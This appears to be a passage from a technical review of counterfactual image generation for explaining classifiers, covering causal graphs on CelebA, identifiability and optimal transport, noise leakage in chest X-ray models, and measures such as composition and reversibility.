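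### Ageing a face under different causal models

Bjøru and colleagues show most clearly how the graph affects explanations of an image classifier. They used CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained two 50-layer networks, one to predict whether a face is young and the other whether it is attractive. Both were more than 80% accurate. For each classifier, they built a causal model from the attributes that correlated most strongly with the label it predicts.

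Bjøru and colleagues found the arrows by using a program to test which attributes were statistically related and a large language model to determine which was the cause. They overruled the data in some places. For example, they judged the correlation between age and gender in CelebA to be an artifact of how the dataset was collected, and required the two to be independent. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling, though they concede that gender probably doesn't affect smiling directly. They defend the arrow as a summary of social expectations that the model leaves out.

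They also had to choose the equations. Grey hair depends on gender, youth and a noise term, and each value of the noise stands for a type of person. Two yes-or-no causes allow 16 types. Bjøru and colleagues excluded implausible ones, such as people who have grey hair only when young, and fitted the rest to the data:

| Type of person | Share |
|---|---|
| Never has grey hair | 77.4% |
| Has grey hair if male and old | 15.1% |
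| Has grey hair if old | 7.1% |
| Has grey hair if male or old | 0.3% |
| Always has grey hair | 0.1% |

We can use this table to carry out abduction by hand. A young woman without grey hair could be any type except the last. The remaining types total 99.9%, and those among them that would have grey hair if old total 7.4%, so the probability that ageing turns her hair grey is 7.4 / 99.9, or about 0.07. For a young man without grey hair, the same calculation gives 22.2 / 99.6, or about 0.22.

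Bjøru and colleagues then asked whether the classifier would label a particular young woman "old" if she were old. They generated four older versions of her photograph. The classifier labelled her old when she had grey hair, glasses or both, and young when she had neither. The probability that it would label her old is therefore the probability that ageing would give her grey hair or glasses, which is 0.121 under their full model.

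They compared this with two other calculations. One keeps the graph but considers every set of equations that fits the data, which gives a range instead of a single number. The other removes all the arrows between attributes, so that changing one attribute leaves the rest alone. The table also includes two results for groups of people:

| Question | Full model | Range over compatible equations | No arrows between attributes |
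|---|---|---|---|
| Would this woman be labelled old if she were old? | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| Would young people labelled young be labelled old if they were old? | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Would young women without make-up, labelled unattractive, be labelled attractive with make-up? | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The direct effect of age on the woman's label is zero. The total effect goes entirely through grey hair and glasses, so without the arrows from age to those attributes, age would have no effect on her label. For young people in general, the arrows hardly matter, because the other signs of age that the generator adds are nearly always enough to change the label. The graph can therefore determine the explanation of a single image even when it has little influence on the average explanation.

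In this case, the arrows in the causal graph mattered much more than the equations or the recovery of the attributes' noise. When Bjøru and colleagues sampled grey hair and glasses without using what the photograph shows about them, the woman's probability was 0.137 instead of 0.121.

The range does not capture all of the uncertainty, because it assumes the causal graph is correct. In the make-up example, the graph has arrows from make-up to a pointy nose and arched eyebrows, on the assumption that make-up changes how these features look. The increase from 0.353 to 0.410 comes from letting them change with the make-up. If the correlation between make-up and pointy noses has another source, such as the way photographers portray some celebrities, the arrows are wrong and the correct answer could be 0.353, which lies outside the range.

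The classifier seems to rely heavily on hair colour. Giving grey hair to people it had labelled young changed the label for 31.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for glasses. The effect was much stronger for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%), and stronger still for men with glasses (81.4%), though there were only 43 of them. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that such a finding should prompt a check for bias before anyone uses the classifier.

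All these figures warrant caution. The generator, StarGAN, works from the whole photograph, so the study recovers noise for the attributes but not for the image. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their independence assumption. They assume instead that the generator overwrites every trace of the old hair colour and age, which they checked only by looking at the results.

The attributes are also crude. CelebA labels everyone as either young or not, so the generator may make a person near the boundary look younger even when age is meant to stay unchanged. If the label then flips, the explanation will show the flip as an effect of whichever attribute the user changed. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the generated faces with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the label changes.

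### Comparisons with Grad-CAM and TCAV

Bjøru and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on some of the same faces. The map highlighted the chin of the man whose label changed with grey hair, and the area around the eyes of a woman whose label didn't change. In the ageing example, it also highlighted the woman's eyes in the original photograph. After the generator made her old without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still labelled her young, and the map highlighted her forehead and chin.

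They argue that saliency maps don't show what would change the label or why the highlighted areas matter, but a map can leave this out and still be faithful. For example, a map of the evidence for "young" in the man's photograph can correctly highlight his chin even if adding grey hair would outweigh that evidence. Nobody knew in advance what these classifiers relied on, so the comparison can't show which explanation is more accurate.

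A more informative comparison is with TCAV, a gradient method that scores named concepts. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal features that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Its score is the share of test pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the output for the chosen label. Bjøru and colleagues compared these scores with the probability that changing an attribute would flip the label from "unattractive" to "attractive", using faces of young people for the latter:

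| Change | Flips, women | Flips, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Remove big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |

Some disagreement is expected because TCAV counts a picture even if the step raises the output only slightly, whereas the probability counts only changes large enough to flip the label. Adding arched eyebrows could therefore raise the output for almost every woman but flip few labels.

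For men, however, the methods disagree about the sign of the effect. According to TCAV, removing arched eyebrows almost never raises the output, yet removing them from the pictures flipped 21.4% of the labels to "attractive". Bjøru and colleagues think that TCAV's direction for eyebrows also picks up features that often accompany them, while their generator changes the eyebrows alone. This is plausible, but the generator might also have changed something else. Settling this would require a classifier whose use of eyebrows is known.

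### Attributes without descendants

The attributes in the TCAV comparison have no descendants in the causal graph, so the arrows had almost no effect on the result. Intervening on an attribute with no descendants changes only that attribute. Every graph that gives the attribute no descendants therefore produces the same attribute values after the intervention, whatever its other arrows are.

The same is true of the attributes in Dash and colleagues' main experiment, which revealed the preference for pale skin. A critic therefore can't dismiss the finding by disputing a distant part of the graph. But the finding also isn't evidence that causal graphs improve explanations, because any editor that changed only skin colour would have produced the same result.

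The separate test with age did use arrows between attributes, but the paper doesn't report the result without them, so we can't tell how much of the measured bias against older faces came through grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline.

The claim that an attribute has no descendants is itself a causal assumption, as the make-up example shows, and it covers only the listed attributes. Suppose pale skin and red lipstick usually occur together in the photographs, but lipstick isn't listed. As Bjøru and colleagues warn, a generator trained on those photographs may learn the two as one concept and add both when asked for pale skin. The explanation would then present an effect of lipstick as an effect of pale skin, even though every arrow in the graph was correct.

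### Hidden common causes

Deep SCMs usually assume that no hidden cause affects two of the variables. Suppose this assumption fails for the digits because some writers use heavier pens, which make strokes both thicker and brighter. Thickening a stroke by one unit might raise its brightness by 1, even though brightness rises by 2 per unit of thickness across the collection. A network that fits the data perfectly would learn a slope of 2 and predict that thickening our digit raises its score by 0.2. The true effect is 0.1, because thickening the strokes doesn't change the pen.

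Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, criticise earlier methods for making this assumption and show how much can depend on it. In their example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. They ask how likely it is that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old, and give three causal models that produce exactly the same data:

- If age causes grey hair, and a person's hair when old is unrelated to what it would be when young, the probability is 0.4.
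- If age causes grey hair, but everyone who has it when young would also have it when old, the probability is 0.25.
- If age has no effect on grey hair and a hidden cause produces the correlation, the probability is 0.

The first two models have the same graph and differ only in their equations. For that graph, we can work out the full range of answers. Let p be the share of young people with grey hair and q the share of old people with grey hair, where p ≤ q and p + q ≤ 1. The probability then lies between (q − p) / (1 − p) and q / (1 − p), which here means between 0.25 and 0.5.

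The width of the range is p / (1 − p), so it is narrow when the effect is rare without its cause. This helps explain the narrow range for the woman in the CelebA example, since only about 0.1% of young women in that model have grey hair. The low end of the range assumes that nobody has grey hair only when young. Bjøru and colleagues assumed this too, which is probably why their figure of 0.121 is at the bottom of its range. They warn that ranges can be much wider for unusual cases, and that two models that fit the data equally well can give opposite explanations, each with certainty.

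If we allow both an arrow from age to grey hair and a hidden common cause, the range in Pan and Bareinboim's example widens to between 0 and 1. The data show old people's hair, but a hidden cause may make them respond to age differently from young people. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

Pan and Bareinboim prove that, even with the correct graph, photographs and their labels don't determine the full distribution of counterfactual images, partly because the image's own noise isn't unique. They therefore set a more modest goal. The user names the features that matter, and the method keeps the probabilities of those features within the range that the graph and data allow. For some features this is enough. In their graph, a hidden cause links age and gender but neither affects the other, so making a man older leaves him a man with probability 1. An ordinary image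 editor trained on many older men and younger women may change a woman's gender when asked to make her older.

The direct effect is less sensitive to these problems. We measure age's direct effect on the label by changing age while keeping hair colour fixed, so the result doesn't depend on whether age or a hidden cause turns hair grey. This still requires a generator that can make a face older without changing its hair.

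## Whether the recovered noise is the true noise

A correct causal graph and unlimited photographs aren't enough to work out what a particular photograph would have looked like with a different attribute, even if no hidden cause affects more than one of the variables.

A picture with only two pixels is enough to show why. Its noise, u = (u₁, u₂), consists of two independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve centred on zero. The attribute a is 0 or 1 and is independent of the noise. Two models could describe how the image x arises:

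| Model | Image when a = 0 | Image when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | u | u |
| Flipping | u | −u |

The Gaussian is symmetric around zero, so −u has the same distribution as u. Both models therefore produce the same distribution of images for each value of a, and more data can't help us distinguish them. Both are also perfectly invertible. Given the image (1, 0) with a = 0, each recovers the noise (1, 0). But under do(a = 1), the steady model gives (1, 0) again and the flipping model gives (−1, 0).

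Suppose a classifier returns "positive" when the first pixel is above zero. Changing the attribute leaves this image's label the same in the steady model but flips it in the flipping model. The classifier's output is correct on each picture, and the labels differ because the two models pair the original with different counterparts.

Rotating the noise by any angle when a = 1 also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the counterfactual of (1, 0) could be any point at distance 1 from the origin.

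Averages are less affected by this problem. In both models half of all images are positive whatever the attribute, so setting a to 1 for every image leaves that share at one half. The bias score of Dash and colleagues is zero in both models, because it subtracts flips in one direction from flips in the other, which gives the change in the overall share of favourable labels. The share of labels that flip, by contrast, is 0% in the steady model and 100% in the flipping one. The proof that ImageCFGen generates Pearl's counterfactual avoids this problem by assuming that the graph and the data determine the equations.

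### What the graph and the photographs determine

A counterfactual is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and labels alone almost never determine the joint distribution of images and their counterfactuals. Adding the correct causal graph isn't enough either. For both results, they assume that the labelled attributes take finitely many values and can be read off the image without error. They allow hidden common causes and put no other restriction on the form of the equations.

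One of their examples applies the sign flip to photographs of people, with no labels for whether they are smiling. In one model, a fair coin decides whether each person smiles. In another, the coin's result is reversed for young people. Half the people of every age smile in both models. If an unsmiling young man is made old, he remains unsmiling in the first model but always smiles in the second. If a classifier responds to smiles, the explanation of its output for this man depends on which model is true.

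Pan and Bareinboim formalise their more modest goal as a counterfactual-consistent estimator. Such a model must reproduce the joint distribution of images and labels exactly, and its counterfactual probabilities for the chosen features must lie within the narrowest range that follows from the graph and the labels. They prove that any model qualifies if it respects the graph and fits the data perfectly. But the chosen features must be labelled, so the guarantee doesn't cover the smile. The guarantee also doesn't determine which value in the range a model gives. In their grey-hair example, the true probability is 0.4, but a model that gives 0.25 or 0.5 also qualifies.

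They tested the method on coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. Higher digits tend to be red, although neither the digit nor the colour causes the other, and they are less likely to have a bar. According to the graph and the data, if a red 3 with a bar had been a 6, it would still be red and would have lost its bar with a probability between 0.66 and 1. The new method stayed within these limits in all four runs, while three competing methods fell outside them. One competitor also often changed the colour. The chosen features did not include the position or thickness of the strokes, so the method does not ensure that counterfactuals get thickness right, even when the classifier being explained responds to it.

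### Invertible equations and ranks

A natural remedy is to restrict the equations. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study equations that are invertible in the noise, meaning that for any fixed values of the direct causes, each outcome comes from exactly one noise value. The steady and flipping models both have this property, so invertibility isn't enough.

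For a variable that is a single number, they prove that one more condition suffices when there are no hidden common causes. The outcome must always rise with the noise or always fall with it, in the same direction for every value of the causes. Each case then keeps its rank. If F_a(x) is the share of outcomes at or below x when the attribute is a, the counterfactual is

x′ = F_a′⁻¹(F_a(x))

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, give a simple example. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when a = 0 and between 1 and 2 when a = 1. We observe 0.8 with a = 0. Three equations fit the data equally well, with u spread evenly between 0 and 1:

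| Equation | Recovered noise | Outcome if a were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = a + u | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| x = a + 1 − u | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x = u when a = 0, x = 2 − u when a = 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The monotonicity condition rules out the last equation, which reverses everyone's rank when the attribute changes. The other two recover different noise but agree on the counterfactual, because replacing u by 1 − u turns one into the other whatever the attribute is. So the recovered noise doesn't have to be the true noise for the counterfactual to be correct. Two invertible models give the same counterfactuals in every case exactly when a fixed relabelling of the noise, the same for every attribute value, turns one model into the other. No such relabelling connects the steady and flipping models, because it would have to leave the noise unchanged when a = 0 and reverse its signs when a = 1.

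The S-shaped brightness rule for the digits satisfies the condition because brightness always rises with its noise. A flow whose output also always rises with the noise, and which fits the data perfectly, will therefore give the right counterfactual brightness. Handwriting style is harder because it has many dimensions and styles have no obvious order. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues note that it wasn't clear how to extend the condition to such variables.

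Their result for several dimensions instead requires data on a third variable that accounts for any link between the attribute and the noise, and that changes the distribution of the noise enough. Suppose the two-pixel images come from several hospitals, and at one of them the noise averages (2, 0) instead of (0, 0). At that hospital, images with a = 1 average (2, 0) in the steady model and (−2, 0) in the flipping model, so the data can now distinguish the models. This requirement is hard to meet for real images. In a theorem for a related causal structure, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues require the variable that shifts the noise to take at least one more value than the image has dimensions. For an X-ray of 192 by 192 pixels, that means at least 36,865 values.

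Many image generators don't meet even the basic condition of invertibility. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and sorts methods by their guarantees. Methods that use arbitrary neural networks as their equations have none. The results of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues cover flows but not autoencoders, which only approximate the noise.

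The survey also describes a check that trains two networks that fit the data and are consistent with the graph, one to maximize the answer to a counterfactual question and the other to minimize it. If the two networks give the same answer, it is identifiable. If we asked how likely the label of (1, 0) is to flip in the two-pixel example, a successful search would return 0 and 1.

### The map that moves the noise least

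De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend monotonicity to many dimensions using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For each value of the attribute, many maps T turn the noise distribution into the right distribution of images. They choose the one that moves points the least, on average:

minimise the average of ‖u − T(u; a)‖²

A theorem by the mathematician Yann Brenier guarantees, under broad conditions, that exactly one map does this, apart from differences that have probability zero. The map is also monotone in the sense that, for any two noise values u and v,

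[T(u; a) − T(v; a)] · (u − v) ≥ 0

The dot product of two vectors is negative when they point more than 90 degrees apart. If the product of the change in noise and the change in image is never negative, the two changes never point more than 90 degrees apart. In one dimension, this means the outcome never falls as the noise rises.

In the two-pixel example, images with a = 1 have the same distribution as the noise. Optimal transport chooses the map that moves points the smallest mean squared distance, which is 0 when every point stays in place, so it selects the steady model. Reversing the signs moves each point by 2u, for a mean squared distance of 8, and breaks the monotonicity rule. A rotation by 60° satisfies that rule, but its mean squared distance is 2, so only the least-distance requirement excludes it.

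The main theorem requires the noise to be independent of the attributes, have as many dimensions as the image, and be uniform over a cube. It also requires the images to fill a bounded convex region with no gaps. Convexity means the average of any two possible images is also a possible image, but averaging two faces pixel by pixel gives a double exposure rather than a realistic face. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding slight random variation to the images to smooth their distribution, and note that weaker conclusions hold under weaker conditions.

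The assumed distribution of the noise is a deeper problem. The paper acknowledges that the true distribution is usually unknown, and that the counterfactual therefore depends partly on which distribution is chosen. It then proves that a unique optimal transport map connects any two candidate distributions, and concludes that nothing is lost by always using the uniform one. This conclusion holds when the noise is a single number, but it can fail when the noise covers two pixels.

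Suppose two-pixel images with a = 0 have independent Gaussian pixels with standard deviations 1 and 2, and those with a = 1 have Gaussian pixels with variance 5 each and covariance 4. We want the counterfactual of the image (1, −3), observed with a = 0.

If we assume noise with standard deviation 1 in both directions, the cheapest maps are

T(u; 0) = (u₁, 2u₂)

T(u; 1) = (2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂)

The recovered noise is (1, −1.5) and the counterfactual image is (0.5, −2).

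If we instead assume noise with standard deviations 1 and 2, the cheapest maps are

T(u; 0) = (u₁, u₂)

T(u; 1) = (11u₁ + 4u₂, 4u₁ + 6.5u₂) / √37

Now the recovered noise is (1, −3) and the counterfactual is about (−0.16, −2.55). Both choices fit the data perfectly and use the optimal transport map for each attribute value, but only the second flips the classifier's label. Uniform distributions over suitable ellipses lead to the same maps, so the Gaussian's long tails aren't responsible.

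The two answers differ because a counterfactual combines two maps. Abduction reverses the map for the old attribute value, then prediction applies the map for the new one. Even if each map is optimal, the combination may not be. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that the combination is guaranteed to be monotone in the ordinary sense only under additional conditions.

### Testing the theory on ellipses

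To test the theory, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues adapted an experiment by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues in which the true counterfactuals are known. The noise is the two half-axes of an ellipse, the attribute is an angle, and the "image" is the pair of coordinates of the point at that angle. Given one point, the model has to generate the rest of the ellipse.

The invertible network of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607% when the angle was independent of the noise, but an error of about 1% when it could use a measured common cause. The new flow with optimal transport had an error of 0.76% in the independent case.

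This is an impressive improvement, but a flow without optimal transport had an error of only 2.30%, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to that flow. Most of the gain over 607% must therefore have come from something other than optimal transport, such as the type of network. Optimal transport made much more difference when the flow could take only two steps from noise to image. The error was then 1.06% with it and 33.6% without it. So the experiment is better evidence that optimal transport makes the calculation efficient than that it is needed to find the true counterfactual.

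De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also generated chest X-rays, for which no true counterfactuals exist. They report better scores than earlier methods but warn that such scores don't imply identification. Their optimal transport version did better than the ordinary flow when they changed a patient's recorded race, but worse when they changed the disease. They suspect that either the noise and the attributes are not independent in these data or their approximation of the optimal transport map was poor.

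### A unique map can still be the wrong one

Uniqueness means that everyone who accepts the same assumptions gets the same counterfactual. That counterfactual would also be the true one if the equation that generated the data were the optimal transport map, or equivalent to it, but there is often no reason to expect this.

Suppose some phones save selfies as mirror images and others don't, and that people turn their heads left and right equally often. If nothing else in the pictures differs between left and right, both kinds of phone produce the same distribution of photographs. For a photograph of a face looking left, the true counterfactual under a change of phone is the same face looking right. But because the two distributions are identical, optimal transport returns the photograph unchanged. A classifier that responds to head direction would give a different output on the true counterfactual,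 and the explanation would miss this.

Other rules also give a unique answer, such as ranking images by their first pixel, then ranking those with the same first pixel by their second, and so on through the whole picture. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues mention this construction and reject it because the answer depends on the order of the pixels. Optimal transport doesn't depend on the order, but it does depend on the choice to minimise squared distance between pixel values. This brings causal counterfactuals closer to minimal-change counterfactuals, whose results also depend on a distance function, but optimal transport minimises an average over the whole distribution and doesn't use the classifier.

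It is sometimes reasonable to assume that ranks are kept. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare this to an assumption in epidemiology that excludes people for whom exposure to a risk factor would *reduce* the risk of disease, and say that its suitability depends on the context. In ageing, a person with unusually large ventricles would plausibly still have unusually large ones ten years later, but it is much less clear what keeping the rank of an entire face would mean.

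Paired images would be better evidence than any of these rules. In the two-pixel example, observing a single case under both values of the attribute, with its noise unchanged, would show whether the signs flip. Such pairs are easy to obtain for a phone camera but impossible for age, because a person can't be photographed at two ages on the same day.

### Traces of the attribute in the noise

The problems so far would remain even if the networks fitted the data perfectly. Trained networks fit the data imperfectly, and one result is that the recovered noise still contains information about the attributes.

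This leakage can start in training. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the optimal transport map by pairing random noise values with training images in small batches. If a batch contains both young and old faces, the pairing gives each face the noise values closest to it, so young and old faces get systematically different noise. To prevent this, they build each batch from images that share the same attribute values.

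In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) measured how much leakage remains. They recovered the noise of chest X-rays and trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict three attributes from it: the view (whether the beam entered the patient from the front or the back), sex, and pleural effusion. The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

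| Image model | View | Sex | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow that receives no attributes | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.636 |
| Flow on pixels, with attributes | 0.972 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Pretrained flow adapted to use attributes | 0.967 | 0.761 | 0.571 |

A model that receives no attributes has to encode all information about them in its noise, so the first row is a point of reference. Adapting the pretrained flow lowered all three figures, but the probes could still predict the view from the noise almost perfectly. The flow on pixels, the kind of model that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use, leaked the most information about effusion. The probes could detect only linear patterns, so they may have missed some leakage.

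The probes reveal imperfect training or numerical errors in recovering the noise. A flow that fits the X-rays perfectly at every attribute value turns each group's images into the same Gaussian noise, whether or not the groups' true noise differs. Xing and colleagues discuss these results as a possible sign that the attributes and the true noise are dependent, for instance because of a hidden common cause, but this test would not detect such a dependence if the flow were perfect.

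For the same reason, a probe result of 0.5 would not show that the recovered noise is the true noise. The steady and flipping models both recover noise that is independent of the attribute, but at least one of them gives the wrong counterfactual.

Leakage can make an explanation wrong. Suppose fluid makes an area of an X-ray 20 units brighter, and one patient's area has a brightness of 120 with fluid, so it would be 100 without. If the network has learned an effect of only 12 units, abduction attributes the other 108 to the patient. Removing the fluid then gives a brightness of 108, because 8 units of the fluid's effect remain in the image. A classifier that reports fluid above 105 would still report it at 108 but not at 100, so the explanation wrongly suggests that the fluid didn't matter.

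The opposite error is also possible. If the network has learned an effect of 28 units, the counterfactual brightness is 92. A classifier with a threshold of 95 then changes its label, although it would have kept the label at the true value of 100. In both cases the recovered noise helps to predict whether the patient has fluid, and a high AUC doesn't show which error has occurred.

It also doesn't show how much the leakage matters. With the flow on pixels, 98.4% of the requested changes of view succeeded, even though a probe could predict the view from the noise almost perfectly, while only 49.7% of the requested changes in effusion succeeded. A probe may easily detect a faint trace spread over thousands of pixels that is too weak to affect a classifier.

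Counterfactual images can still be useful for auditing when the recovered noise is imperfect. Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusion on ten sets of X-rays, with the correlation between view and disease increasing from set to set. They then generated a counterfactual of each test X-ray as if it had been taken from the other view. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% for the unbiased classifier to 47% for the most biased one, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Ordinary edits such as mirroring and colour changes produced no such rise. The same generator made the counterfactuals for all ten classifiers, so the increase must come from the classifiers.

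Xing and colleagues don't claim to know whether the prediction for a particular patient would have changed if the hospital had taken the X-ray from the other side. They describe their counterfactuals as relative to the fitted model.

### Counterfactuals without recovering the image's noise

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* questions whether recovering the image's noise is necessary. It distinguishes abduction, which relies on a stated causal model, from inversion, a numerical procedure that finds an input from which a generator reproduces the image. The two coincide when the generator was trained as the causal model's image equation. If the generator was trained for another purpose, the recovered input is not guaranteed to be the causal model's noise.

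The method borrows a technique from image editing. The attributes are single numbers, and the method still infers their noise and uses the causal graph to calculate their new values. For the image, it uses a flow network that has learned the velocity v, which is the direction and speed at which an image moves as it gradually turns into random noise. The usual procedure follows these velocities from the image to the noise using the old attributes, then back to an image using the new ones.

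The inversion-free procedure edits the picture directly. Let x be the original image, z the edited image so far, and ε a fresh random draw. At time t, which runs from near 1 down to 0, the procedure does the following:

1. Mix some of the random draw into the original, giving x + t(ε − x).
2. Shift the edited image by the same amount, giving z + t(ε − x).
3. Calculate the velocity of the mixed original with the old attributes a, and of the mixed edit with the new attributes a′.
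4. Move the edited image according to the difference, averaged over several draws.

In symbols, starting from z = x,

dz = average over ε of [v(z + t(ε − x), t, a′) − v(x + t(ε − x), t, a)] dt

If the attributes don't change, the two velocities are equal and the image stays the same. Inverting and regenerating the image may not reproduce it exactly, because small numerical errors accumulate in both directions.

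This avoids a difficult calculation, but it doesn't make the counterfactual identifiable. In the two-pixel example, the distributions for a = 0 and a = 1 are the same, so a perfectly trained network gives the same velocities for both. The difference is zero, and the method returns (1, 0). An ordinary flow and optimal transport also return (1, 0). If the flipping model is true, all three are wrong, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that they have found the true counterfactual.

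The paper sets aside identification by optimal transport because pretrained generators don't meet the conditions. It also proves that if two methods produce the requested attributes exactly, any measure calculated from those attributes will give both the same result. Such measures therefore can't show which method has kept the rest of the picture true to the individual.

Inversion-free editing, which doesn't recover the noise, can also leave traces of the original attribute. The edit starts from the original image, so part of the old value remains if the network responds too weakly to the attribute. In a test on brain scans that aimed to enlarge the ventricles to the size of the largest 5%, inversion achieved 82.1% of the requested change on average, and the inversion-free method achieved 46.8%. But when the researchers then reversed the change, the inversion-free method came much closer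 to the original scan, with a perceptual distance of 0.047 against 0.435 for inversion. Inversion also produced unstable results for 15 of 273 images, and the inversion-free method for none.

The results on CelebA were more favourable to the new method. Using one network trained from scratch and the same amount of computation, it changed all four tested attributes more effectively than inversion did. It also altered the photograph less when changing a person's apparent age. But for many requests, this network produced similar-looking faces regardless of the original photograph. Neither the scores for attribute change nor those for similarity to the original detected this.

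## Whether the generated image changes only what was asked

A generator asked to make a patient's chest X-ray look ten years older may also blur it slightly. If a classifier detects fluid from a sharp line at the bottom of the lung, the blur weakens the line, and the output for "fluid" might drop from 0.8 to 0.4. The classifier did respond to the new image, but it would be wrong to attribute the drop to age, because the blur caused it. Similarly, if a generator adds glasses to every face it ages, an effect of the glasses could be mistaken for an effect of age.

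Let x be the original image, x′ the correct counterfactual and x̂ the image that the generator actually makes. The change in the classifier's score S has two parts:

S(x̂) − S(x) = [S(x′) − S(x)] + [S(x̂) − S(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect we want, and the second is the generator's error. We can measure only their sum, because nobody has x′ for a real photograph. Dash and colleagues use a reconstruction as the base image, which can cancel blur that both images share, but not a fault that appears only when an attribute changes.

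### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Researchers therefore check properties that a correct counterfactual must have. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues derived three measures from Pearl's theory in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*. Let f(x, a, a′) be the image that a generator returns for image x with attributes a when we request attributes a′.

- **Composition:** requesting the attributes that the image already has (a null intervention) should return the same image. The error is d(x, f(x, a, a)), where d is a distance between images.
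- **Reversibility:** changing the attributes and then changing them back should also return the original. The error is d(x, f(f(x, a, a′), a′, a)). This requirement applies only if each image and its attributes fit exactly one value of the noise.
- **Effectiveness:** the new image should have the requested attributes. A judge J_k, usually another trained network, reads attribute k from the image, and the measure compares J_k(f(x, a, a′)) with the requested value a′_k.

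Monteiro and colleagues tested several models on handwritten digits in random colours. These are the results for changing the digit while keeping its hue:

| Model | Composition error | Correct new digit | Hue error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% | 1.38% | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder without its encoder | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.32% | 19.04 |
| Full autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 1.29% | 7.67 |
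| Adversarial generator | 4.92 | 94.3% | 1.60% | 9.22 |

The first model leaves the image unchanged, so its composition and reversibility are perfect. The second draws a new digit with the requested attributes without using the original image, so it is effective but does not preserve the handwriting. The full autoencoder avoids both extremes, but its errors accumulate. After ten consecutive null interventions, its composition error had risen to 17.36, close to that of an unrelated digit.

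The hue column measures whether the generator also changed an attribute it should have left alone. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the same autoencoder on digits whose colour depended on their class, its hue error rose from 1.29% to 10.74%, because it recoloured digits when asked to change only their class. The error was only 2.31% when 1% of the training digits had random colours and they resampled the data to break the correlation. A few exceptions in the training data can therefore help a generator separate two attributes, provided training gives them enough weight.

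### What good scores leave open

Real methods can come close to the extreme case of a model that returns its input. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* compared several diffusion models on changing the class of a digit. DiffSCM, an earlier method, had the lowest reversibility error, at 1.31, while the paper's new methods ranged from 2.53 to 3.42. But only 17% of DiffSCM's images showed the requested digit, compared with more than 97% for the new methods.

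A method can also guarantee a perfect composition score by design, as the procedure in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* does. Its score would be perfect even if the network had learned nothing about the attributes. The procedure does not guarantee a perfect score for the round trip.

A generator can score perfectly on all three measures and still have a fault. Suppose it adds glasses whenever it makes a face old and removes them when it makes the face young again. It passes the null intervention and the round trip, and the age judge detects the requested age. Only a judge trained to detect glasses would reveal the problem, and nobody trains a judge for an attribute that isn't on the list. The measures also can't resolve the identifiability problem, because the steady and flipping models of the two-pixel picture get the same scores.

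The judges make mistakes too. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues checked one of them against simulated brain scans for which they had the correct counterfactuals. They made two versions of each of 2,002 simulated brains, with and without a small deformation in one region. They then trained two generators, MACAW (a normalising flow) and a hierarchical autoencoder, to add the deformation.

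The judge detected the deformation in all the correct counterfactuals, 98.0% of MACAW's images and 83.9% of the autoencoder's. But comparison with the correct counterfactuals showed that MACAW had also altered many other parts of the brain, and that the autoencoder generally made the requested change more accurately. The judge failed to detect the deformation in some images where the autoencoder had made the change almost perfectly.

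To separate the two kinds of error, Stanley and colleagues treat the correct change z and the generated change ẑ as lists of pixel differences and compute

effectiveness = (ẑ · z) / ‖z‖²

amplification = √(‖ẑ‖² − (effectiveness × ‖z‖)²)

Suppose the correct change brightens one pixel by 10 and leaves a second alone, while the generator brightens the first by 9 and the second by 4. The generator's effectiveness is 90/100 = 0.9, and its amplification, the size of the unrequested change, is √(97 − 81) = 4. The experiment shows that a judge can recognise every correct counterfactual and still rank the worse generator higher, though the ranking of these two generators may not hold for other images or larger changes.

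### Attribute amplification

Training a generator using a judge's scores can cause unrequested changes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained their hierarchical autoencoder further with a fixed judge that scored the counterfactual images, to stop the autoencoder from ignoring changed attributes. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* that this extra training also exaggerated attributes nobody had asked to change.

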